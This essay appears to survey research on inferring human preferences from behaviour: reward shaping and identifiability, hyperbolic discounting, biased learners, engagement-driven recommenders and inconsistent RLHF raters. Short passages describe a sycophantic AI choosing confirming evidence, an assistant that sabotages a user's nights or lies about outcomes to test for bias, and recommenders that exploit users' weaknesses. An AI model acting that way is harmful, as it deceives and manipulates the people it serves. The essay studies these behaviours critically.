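An observer can always fit a driver's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the driver chooses it, r(s, a) = log π(a | s). Putting these rewards into the softmax rule gives back the original probabilities. The probabilities in each situation sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every situation has a value of 0 and nothing beyond the next turn matters to the driver. This is usually wrong, because drivers choose turns to reach a destination. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that many methods make a similar assumption without stating it.

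The logarithm is one member of a large family. If r fits the driver's choices, then so does

r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where h assigns any number at all to each situation. Subtracting h(s) lowers every option at s equally, so it doesn't affect the choice there, and it cancels what the previous action added. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described this change in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. On a road map, it could mean adding 1 to the reward for every road into the town centre and subtracting 1 from every road out, with γ equal to 1. A route that passes through the centre gains nothing overall, and all routes that end there gain the same 1. No driver would change her route, so route choices can't show how much drivers like being in the centre.

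Cao and colleagues proved that, for a softmax chooser in a fixed environment, the shaped rewards are the only ones that fit the choices. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each situation must sum to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined.

The town changes its one-way system, so the coast road now leads to the station car park and the inland road to the harbour. The table compares three rewards that all fit the old choices, with γ set to 1 because the trip is short.

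| | She likes the coast road | She likes the harbour | Logarithm of her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the coast road | 1 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Reward for the inland road | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Reward for parking at the harbour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for parking at the station | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted coast trips, old layout | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted coast trips, new layout | 73% | 27% | 73% |

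The second reward is a shaped version of the first, with h equal to −1 at the harbour and 0 elsewhere. No amount of data from the old layout could distinguish the two rewards, but they give opposite predictions for the new one. The logarithm happens to give the same prediction as the first reward here, so it is wrong if what she likes is the harbour.

The same failure occurs in simulated robots. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely when the training method mixed the reward with the dynamics of its original body, but it developed a new crawling gait when the reward came from a method designed to separate the two. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car with rewards inferred from city traffic could have similar trouble in the countryside.

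### Assumptions that single out one reward

To get a unique answer, the observer has to assume values for the undetermined numbers. Economists often choose an anchor action in each situation and take its reward as known. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) studied people reading serialised fiction, who can always stop, and set the reward for stopping to zero. The value of reading another chapter then follows from how often readers continue. For the driver, the observer could set the rewards for the inland road and both car parks to zero, which makes the coast road worth 1.

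Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If the harbour is worth 1 more than the station, the anchored reward is wrong even though it fits every trip in the old layout. The guarantee for Fu and colleagues' method instead requires that the result of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on the situation a person is in, not on what she does there. At the fork, the roads are actions and the car parks are situations, so under this restriction the whole difference is attributed to the harbour. Two respectable assumptions therefore each produce a unique reward from the same trips, but the two rewards imply different reasons for her driving along the coast.

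The observer also needs to know what the driver believes about where each road leads. Observers usually assume that her beliefs match the facts, an assumption economists call rational expectations. If she takes the coast road because she wrongly thinks the harbour is closer to her office, an observer who makes this assumption may conclude that she enjoys the view.

An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, Rust and Kin-Ping Wong (2025) did this for professional tennis servers, assuming a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They used where players aimed their serves at each score, along with some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, to infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the servers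 play less well than they could. The assumed reward is plausible in a sport with clear rules, but if a player was protecting a sore shoulder, the method would mistake this for a strange belief about serving. Outside games, an observer rarely has such good grounds for assuming either the reward or the beliefs.

The value we infer for the harbour also depends on the discount factor, γ. If the coast road's whole advantage comes from the harbour, the harbour must be worth 1 more than the station when γ is 1, and 2 more when γ is one half. If γ is 0, the driver ignores what lies beyond the road, so the harbour can't explain her choice. Researchers usually take γ as known. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can determine it, but only under rational expectations and certain restrictions on the rewards.

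### Watching the same driver in two layouts

The observer can also use the new one-way system, which made the predictions diverge, to measure the preference for the coast road separately from the preference for the harbour. Let x be the coast road's advantage over the inland road, and y the harbour's advantage over the station. In the old layout, her choices show that x + y = 1. In the new one, the coast road leads to the station, so her choices show the value of x − y. If she now takes each road half the time, then x − y = 0, so x and y are each half a point.

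Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the same reward explains choices in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, it can be identified up to a constant, which has no effect on choices. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plain reading of "sufficiently different", in which the method fails if shaping the reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second can produce the same function.

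Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the condition in principle but give unreliable estimates. Suppose each road in the new layout leads to the other car park only one time in ten. Her choices then show x + 0.8y, and subtracting this from x + y leaves 0.2y. An error of 0.05 in either measurement shifts the estimate of y by 0.25, which is half its true value if y is 0.5.

The harder requirement to meet with people is that nothing else changes. In the first week of the new layout, the driver may take the coast road because she doesn't know where it now goes, and the observer would mistake this for a love of the view. She may also be in more of a hurry during the roadworks, which could change how noisy her choices are. If the observer compares two drivers instead of two layouts, both drivers must want the same things. The theorem also assumes the softmax rule in both environments,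 so it doesn't help with the unknown rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann studied.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward that fits instead of choosing one. They use several imperfect demonstrators and set a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. They discard any reward under which someone exceeds their limit, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Reporting this set is more honest than reporting a single reward, but the limits are assumptions about how rational people are. The set also always includes a reward that is equal for every action, because nobody can fall short under it.

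### People who change their minds as time passes

Most of this work assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. Many experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, the benefits have a reward of 30, and k is 1. In advance, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home, worth 0.

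A resolute person exercises despite the temptation to go home. A naive person buys a gym membership but then goes home instead of exercising, and a sophisticated person foresees doing this and never buys one. The same reward can therefore produce three different records of behaviour, so an observer who wants to infer the reward needs to know which kind of person is choosing.

Skalse and Abate prove that even when an observer knows this and knows exactly how the person discounts, unlimited data can leave the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under another form of discounting. This matters for a machine meant to help the person, because its designers might give it exponential discounting so that it doesn't share the person's changes of mind.

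Suppose the driver at the fork gives the car park half weight, so that her choices in the old layout show x + y/2 = 1. The coast road could be worth 1 more to her than the inland road, with the car parks equal, or it could be worth 3 more, with the harbour car park worth 4 less than the station one. A machine that gives the car park a weight of 0.9 would choose the coast road in the first case, where that route is ahead by 1. It would choose the inland road in the second case, where the coast route is behind by 0.6 (3 − 3.6 = −0.6).

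In nearly every environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps, such a second reward exists unless the two forms of discounting agree about the next step. The theorem doesn't show that this second reward is likely. Perhaps few drivers love a road and hate the car park at the end of it that much. An observer who knows this can reasonably dismiss the second reward, but must have learned it from something other than the driver's choices.

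### Predictions that don't need the reward

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that choices can determine the answers to some "what if" questions even when they don't determine the reward. In their examples of firms entering or leaving a market and farmers deciding how to use land, the data determine the answers to some questions but not others.

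*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that the logarithm of the driver's choice probabilities can be used to compare policies. In the old layout, always taking the coast road is worth 1 more than always taking the inland road under every reward in the table. With the logarithm as the reward, the difference is −0.31 − (−1.31) = 1. Shaping changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. An observer can therefore rank policies for her without knowing whether she likes the view or the harbour, as long as the roads lead where they did before.

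Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to put confidence intervals around such comparisons, and cover the case where some options disappear and people choose again among the rest. Their method still assumes the softmax rule and a known discount factor. It measures value in units of the noise because, as with the viewing log, choices can't determine β. These requirements are fairly mild for recommending routes on existing roads.

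Predicting behaviour under new dynamics is harder, but observing people in several environments can help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) studies people who share a reward but face different dynamics. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper proved that enough variety among those environments can guarantee correct behaviour in a new one, even if part of the reward still cannot be identified.

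Economists often have to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, at a rate that has varied little, so economists can't tell directly from past data what a large cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The calculation depends on assumptions that are hard to check before the taxes change.

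A field experiment can test such assumptions more severely than a hidden week of the same log can. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which researchers fitted a model to a control group and then accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave under changed conditions. The cases are a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin and the study of serialised fiction. This accuracy is good evidence that the models had the right rewards for the features the experiments changed. But two rewards that predict the same behaviour in both conditions would pass the test equally well, and they could still predict different behaviour in a third.

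## A biased user who looks like an unbiased one

The driver at the fork knew how much she liked each road, and her occasional wrong turns didn't favour either one. Many human mistakes consistently favour one option, and people often make them while they are still finding out what works for them. An observer who knows which systematic mistake to expect can correct for it, but it is much harder to tell from someone's actions whether they are making one at all.

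### Building known biases into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote programs that infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. In their main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. The program can attribute her choice to naive hyperbolic discounting, like the gym member's. From a distance she prefers the café, and she doesn't foresee how tempting the donuts will be when she reaches the shop. Beth has similar tastes but more foresight, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

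Evans and colleagues then gave the program a record of one person's three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the café. A model that treats mistakes as random noise infers that this person prefers donuts, but the program gave a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Of 50 people shown the same record, 54% also judged that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so people in general may be evenly split. Evans and colleagues could score the program only against human judgement, and they named finding another standard as a priority.

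A few actions often fit several explanations. If Alice goes to the further of two shops, she may not have known that the nearer one was open, or she may like the further one better. Researchers still work on estimating particular biases, for instance in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), but such a program can only find biases that its designers included.

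### People who are still learning

These models also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the counterexample of someone who watches films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers. Their early choices are experiments, and an observer who treats them as settled preferences will misjudge what the person likes.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple version of this problem. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose success rates the chooser doesn't know, like a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, a robot sees which option a person requests but not the result, and it can supply a different option. If the person always requests whatever has done best so far, and the robot always supplies the most frequent request, the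 pair can settle permanently on a worse option. A robot that occasionally supplies each of the other options avoids this, as long as the person most often requests the option with the best average. The person sees the true result every time, so the robot changes what they try without deceiving them.

How well someone chooses alone is a poor guide to how much a robot can help. A person who repeats an option after every success and switches after every failure never settles on the best one. But the robot can infer each result from the person's next request, so it can learn as much as if it had seen the results itself.

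The 2026 work on learning agents extends this from one repeated choice to people who move between situations, and examines what an observer can infer about the reward function itself. Its negative result for no-regret learners has a short proof. Someone who picks the same option every day makes no mistake if that option is the only good one, or if all the options are equally good, so her record can't show how much she would mind losing it. The positive result, for people who choose by the Boltzmann rule, assumes that their estimates of what is good converge on the truth, which some biases prevent.

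### Two men with the same record

A man who sleeps badly chooses each evening between two bedtime routines, reading and breathing exercises. Reading gives him a good night's sleep 90% of the time, and the exercises 50%. The assistant on his phone sees only which routine he starts.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models such a user as someone who reasons well from faulty impressions. He considers a range of success rates plausible for each routine, and that range narrows with experience. Each evening he draws one rate at random from each range and picks the routine with the higher draw, a standard method called Thompson sampling. In the morning he updates his beliefs based on how the night seemed to him.

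The simplest bias is fixed, so it doesn't depend on what he believes. Let u be the probability that he recognises a good night as good, and v the probability that he mistakes a bad night for a good one. If a routine's true success rate is μ, the rate at which it seems to succeed is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

The first term covers good nights that he recognises, and the second covers bad nights that he mistakes for good ones. Suppose he is a pessimist who recognises only half his good nights and never mistakes a bad one, so u is 0.5 and v is 0. Reading then seems to work 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, and the exercises 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

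Imagine a second man who judges every night correctly, but for whom reading really works only 45% of the time and the exercises 25%. If both men start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to choose reading on the first evening. If they choose it, each has a 45% chance of recording a good night. They are therefore equally likely to reach any given set of beliefs by the second evening, and the same reasoning applies to every evening after that. Biechy and colleagues use this argument to prove that the two men produce every possible sequence of choices with exactly the same probability, however long the assistant watches.

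Any rule that tries to identify the biased man from his choices therefore misclassifies at least one of the two men at least half the time. The result about personal archives in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* holds for the same reason. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, two standard machine-learning classifiers and the theoretically best rule were each correct about 50% of the time. Given the proof, this mainly confirms that the simulation works as intended.

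The two men need different help. A sleeping pill that works on 60% of nights would be a clear improvement for the second man and a serious loss for the first. The assistant can at least tell that reading is the better routine for both of them, but only because the pessimist's bias preserves the order of the options. Some biases reverse it:

| | Reading | Breathing exercises |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 90% | 50% |
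| Apparent rate if u = 0.5 and v = 0 | 45% | 25% |
| Apparent rate if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8 | 35% | 55% |

A man with the bias in the last row will come to favour the exercises, and his record will match that of an unbiased man for whom they really are better.

This ambiguity is narrower than the one Armstrong and Mindermann proved, because here the observer knows exactly how the man turns beliefs into choices. Evidence about real outcomes can resolve it. A sleep tracker would show whether reading gives him a good night 90% of the time or 45%. A simulated observer that could see the true results learned to distinguish the two kinds of user.

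A sleep tracker can help only because a man can sleep well without realising it. If he were choosing between comedies, and success meant enjoying one, it is hard to say what it would mean for him to enjoy a film that seemed unenjoyable to him. Biechy and colleagues assume that there is an objective result behind every impression. That is reasonable for hours of sleep, but where success consists in how something seems to the person, there may be no fact that distinguishes the biased user from the unbiased one.

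### The confirmation trap

Confirmation bias is the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In the version that Biechy and colleagues study, the man always recognises a good night, but the more he trusts a routine, the more likely he is to mistake a bad night for a good one.

Suppose he begins by trusting the breathing exercises as much as if he had already had two good nights with them and one bad. He expects them to work two times in three, so his doubt is one third. In one simulated version of the bias, he notices a share of bad nights equal to the square of his doubt, which is one in nine at first. After ten nights that all seemed good, his doubt is one thirteenth, and he notices one bad night in 169. These chances shrink so fast that he may never notice a bad night again. The chance that he tries reading also shrinks, unless he initially thought that reading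 might be almost perfect. He therefore has a positive probability of doing the exercises every night forever and growing ever surer that they work.

Without the bias, Thompson sampling finds the best option and the average loss per round falls towards zero. In a simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds. The best option worked 80% of the time, but 1,824 of the 4,000 biased users got stuck on one that worked 50% of the time. They had started with a strong preference for it, which made them more likely to get stuck.

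Experiments suggest that people adjust their expectations more after experiences that match those expectations. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) reports this bias in people who learn from rewards. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) finds it in all three of its tasks, in which people judged their own pain, other people's pain and mental effort. Neither result shows that anyone stays trapped forever, which depends on the exact form of the bias when a person is nearly certain.

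A person can also get stuck on a belief without being biased, if the evidence they see is slanted. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an AI system that picks examples to fit what its user already believes. A user who reasons perfectly but takes these examples for independent evidence grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. If the man's assistant keeps sending him success stories about breathing exercises, his loyalty to the exercises may come more from the assistant's bias than from his own.

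### Making an option fail on purpose

The observer in the last section could tell two preferences apart by watching a driver in two road layouts. Biechy and colleagues likewise have the observer change the conditions, by making one option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user notices the failures and stops choosing that option, while a user with strong confirmation bias takes them for successes and keeps choosing it.

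Suppose the man now expects the exercises to work five times in six, as if he had had five good nights with them and one bad. The assistant makes him do them on sixteen evenings and ruins each night by waking him at three. If he is unbiased, he has now counted five good nights out of 22, or 23%, and will probably try something else. If he takes every ruined night for a good one, he has counted 21 out of 22, or 95%, and will almost certainly carry on. The observer then needs to see only his next choice to judge whether he is biased.

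Biechy and colleagues prove that if the bias is strong enough, an observer can tell the two kinds of user apart as reliably as they like after a finite number of failures. In one setting, their formula guaranteed this after 260 failures, but in simulation 16 were enough to classify 95% of users correctly. This setting was an easy case because, by their formula, the biased users noticed only about one failure in 3,600 at the start of the test.

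The test doesn't work on the pessimist, because he never mistakes a bad night for a good one. He and his unbiased twin record all sixteen failures the same way and keep behaving identically. A run of guaranteed good nights should distinguish them, since the pessimist would recognise only half of them as good. Forced failures do distinguish an unbiased user from one whose fixed bias turns some failures into successes, but the theorem doesn't show how quickly. The proof that observation fails covers only fixed biases, and no one knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

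The man may also stay for reasons other than biased learning. If his confidence rests on 500 good nights and 100 bad ones, sixteen more bad nights lower his estimate only from 83% to 81%, and he is right to carry on. The observer therefore has to know how much experience the man started with. The man may also stay from habit, noticing all sixteen bad nights but repeating his choice anyway. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* separates this tendency to repeat a choice, called perseverance, from biased learning.

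Biechy and colleagues also tried the test with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. With only a record of choices, it did no better than chance. When it was also given which failures were forced, its yes-or-no verdicts were right at most 68% of the time. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at best gave a biased user a higher score than an unbiased one in 92% of pairs. The record of forced failures therefore contained a usable signal, but the model was poor at turning it into a verdict.

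In another experiment, the same model played the user. It always reported successes correctly, but after reading a history in which an option had usually worked, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes. The rate peaked when the model expected success 83% of the time, like the man who expects five good nights in six. This bias is much milder than the one the sixteen-round test caught so quickly, in simulated users who took nearly every failure for a success. People's biases may be milder too, and Biechy and colleagues haven't yet tried the test on people.

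### What the test costs the person

The most obvious problem is that the assistant has to ruin 16 of the man's nights or lie to him about how he slept. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use. They also think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that any trial should require the person's consent and keep the stakes low.

The paper describes a gentler version of the test in which the observer never forces a choice. The assistant spoils the night only if the man chooses the exercises himself. An unbiased man soon stops choosing them, so his bad nights end. In simulation, this cut an unbiased user's average number of failures from 16.1 to 9.6, although the test took 27 rounds instead of 16. The biased user, whom the test is supposed to help, benefits much less because he keeps choosing the exercises and so still has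 most of the bad nights.

The gentler version is also less sensitive. It worked when biased users initially noticed about one failure in twelve, but when they noticed about one in nine, it didn't reach the target within 600 rounds. Forcing the choice still worked for those users, after about 24 failures.

Asking for the man's consent could undermine the test. If he knows that the assistant is sabotaging the exercises, the failures are no evidence of how well they normally work, so even an unbiased man should ignore them. If he only suspects it, the test may change the bias it is meant to measure. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* finds that people favour good news more when the source is less reliable. On a scale where 0 means that good and bad news count equally, the bias towards good news was about 0.4 for sources with 50% or 75% credibility and 0.17 for fully credible ones. The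 finding depends on how one measures the bias, but a user who distrusts his assistant could look more biased than he normally is.

A more honest test would use true evidence that the man can check. The assistant could show him the tracker's record of his last twenty nights with the exercises and see whether he changes his routine. This would probably be slower and less conclusive than sabotage, but it could help him whether or not he is biased. It would still not settle what he wants, since he may accept the record and keep doing the exercises because he likes them.

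### What a finished video is evidence of

Companies that recommend videos usually have plenty of data on engagement, meaning how much people click, watch and come back. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, built a simulation in which biases affect engagement as much as preferences do. Every day a recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user. Five numbers describe how the video matches things people value, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five preferences and five weaknesses on the same scales. The probability that the user watches to the end is

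e^(−a − b)

where a is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and b is the squared distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit is 10 − 100a, compared with 0 for doing something else. Tricks make a video harder to stop watching but add nothing to its value.

One video has a = 0.07 and b = 0.70. The user finishes it with 46% probability and gains 3 points. Another has a = 0.124 and b = 0.137. It suits the user's tastes less but appeals much more to their weaknesses, so they finish it with 77% probability and lose 2.4 points.

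The averages over 150 simulated users were close to these figures. With a recommender that was given both their preferences and their weaknesses and designed to get videos watched to the end, users finished about 77% of videos and ended with about −2.4 points. With one that always showed the video closest to their preferences, they finished about 46% and ended with about +3. Recommenders initially given only the preferences, or only the weaknesses, learned the rest from what people watched and became more like the first recommender. The one given only preferences did the least harm at first, then became worse for its users as it learned their weaknesses.

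Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system that knows people's biases is more dangerous than one that knows their values. The simulation gives at least as much reason to worry about the system's goal, because a recommender that knew everything about its users harmed them only when it tried to maximise completed videos. Whether users end up worse off than if they had done something else also depends on the number 10 in the formula for their benefit. If that number were 15, the first system would leave them with +2.6 points, but the gap of more than 5 points between the two systems would remain.

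The formula also shows why completed videos are weak evidence of what people value. It treats a and b the same way, so swapping the labels "preference" and "weakness" would not change which videos any user watches. No viewing log could therefore show which five numbers describe what the user values. Gorman and Armstrong chose them by making a normative assumption.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified angry content hostile to political opponents, and users said they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to suit themselves, and their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising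 one even less than a random ordering did.

At Netflix, engagement and reported satisfaction rose together. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix at the time, analysed an experiment with 8.5 million subscribers. Some kept the old recommender for 60 days while others received every improvement as it came out. The second group watched 0.37% more hours, watched at least half an hour of 1.3% more titles (or the whole title, if it was shorter), and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the average title they watched was no better a match, and the share of titles that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommendations led people to watch some extra titles that they liked a little less. Those titles may still have been worth watching, but thumbs-up ratings can't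 show whether people would have been better off doing something else, such as sleeping.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model that allows for both kinds of result. Its users sometimes choose in the moment what they don't want on reflection, and the platform measures only how long they stay. Changing the content in some directions makes users stay longer and feel happier, while other directions make them stay longer but feel less happy. In some directions, engagement rises steadily until users abruptly quit, so a platform that relies on engagement alone may find out that it was making them unhappy only when they leave.

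## Raters who score the same AI answer differently

What people watch depends on their weaknesses as well as their preferences, so a company may do better to ask them what they think. Developers who train language models with RLHF do this on a large scale by collecting ratings, and they treat each rating as a measurement of a preference the rater already has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings may not measure an existing preference. To support this, they searched two published datasets for people who contradicted themselves.

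The first dataset comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. They scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They saw the requests but no answers.

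### Finding people who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two requests are in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In PRISM, they collected pairs of requests that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9. In PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice, they lowered the minimum to 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

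By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (19.9%), and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both figures include pairs that a careful person could well score differently. Almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical requests, but only 65 had identical answers, and a person can prefer one of two different answers without contradicting themselves.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other in four of them. In one of those four, about a school's student records, the request for personal details scored 23 points higher on average than the request about grades, as they expected. Yet every rater who scored the two at least 15 points apart added to the 35.7%.

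The other three pairs are a fairer test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests in each pair differ only in wording. For these pairs, 29% of the differences were larger than 15 points and 17% were larger than 30. Differences that large were rare for a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs (5%) and more common for two technical pairs (22% and 24%). One of the technical pairs asks how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous levels while overriding its safety systems. One person scored the first version 100 and the second 0. The average scores were 80 and 65, which suggests that wording influenced many raters in the same direction. But the higher-scoring version asks for a rapid increase in reactivity, and some raters may have thought this worse than maximising power output, which the other version asks for.

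Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% of which were inconsistent. PRISM showed raters up to four answers to their opening question. Four answers make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same question. If these make up most of the larger pool, the 56% mainly reflects raters liking some answers more than others.

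In a stricter comparison in 2024, Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored identical answers to the same request. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. Most of these answers came from related models and appeared together on the screen, so people could see that they were the same. The result therefore shows how consistently people use the slider, but it is weak evidence of whether they would give the same score a week later.

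### Answers without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several political issues, people's earlier and later answers to the same question were only weakly related. Many apparently had no stable attitude to report. Researchers call answers given without a real opinion non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers often changes sharply when a survey lets people say "don't know".

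A constructed preference, which a person forms only when asked, reflects things the person cares about, but a different question may bring different considerations to mind. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated an example known as preference reversal, in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. An observer would infer opposite rankings from the choices and the prices, and there may be no single ranking behind both.

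People's judgements of AI models also depend on how researchers ask. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models side by side. Each person then ranked the four conversations and scored them from 0 to 100. People ranked and scored the same conversation highest in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Their scores and the price they said they would pay for a subscription favoured the same model 72.3% of the time. Some of the mismatches probably occurred because a person liked two conversations about equally. The mismatches would count as preference reversal in Lichtenstein and Slovic's sense only if they predictably favoured one kind of conversation.

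Non-attitudes and constructed preferences should produce different patterns in the data. If someone has no opinion, their answers should vary even when nothing about the question changes, and should not be consistent with their answers to related questions or with their behaviour. If someone constructs a preference, their answers should shift in a predictable direction when the wording, option order or method of asking changes.

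These patterns are hard to tell apart for a single rater. Suppose a rater compares the same two answers on two occasions. If she has no preference and picks at random, she will agree with herself half the time. If she has a weak preference and picks her favourite three times out of four, she will agree with herself 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Over 20 repeated comparisons, we would expect 10 agreements in the first case and 12 or 13 in the second, but chance alone often changes the count by two or more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater as a basic check, which would identify a very erratic rater but couldn't reliably distinguish a weak preference from none.

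### Forty-four contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues next looked for the clearest contradictions in PRISM. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 had the same request, answer and model. The researchers sorted these 44 into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
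| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a user's remark about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the 44 cases include only people whose scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. The percentages also depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. Ghafouri and colleagues considered what the request was about, how good the answer was, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They couldn't think of a preference that would lead someone to score the same greeting both 10 and 100, so they called this a non-attitude. The Kanye West answer could seem either balanced or evasive, so they concluded that the rater had constructed a different judgement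 each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 contradictions about generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take this as a sign that their categories capture something real, but it is weak evidence because they used the type of content to help choose the category. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

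Some of the 44 may not be repeated judgements. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people saw two answers from the same model at once, and these were sometimes identical. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to a user's thanks. In three of the examples, one score is high and the other is exactly 50. That could happen if both sliders started in the middle and the person moved only one. If so, the 50 is a missing answer and doesn't show whether the person had an opinion.

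### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They measured inconsistency without repeated ratings, by grouping the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do in general, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

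To see how rater inconsistency affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Together, these are 28 of 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine them. If so, removing the less consistent raters would change only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

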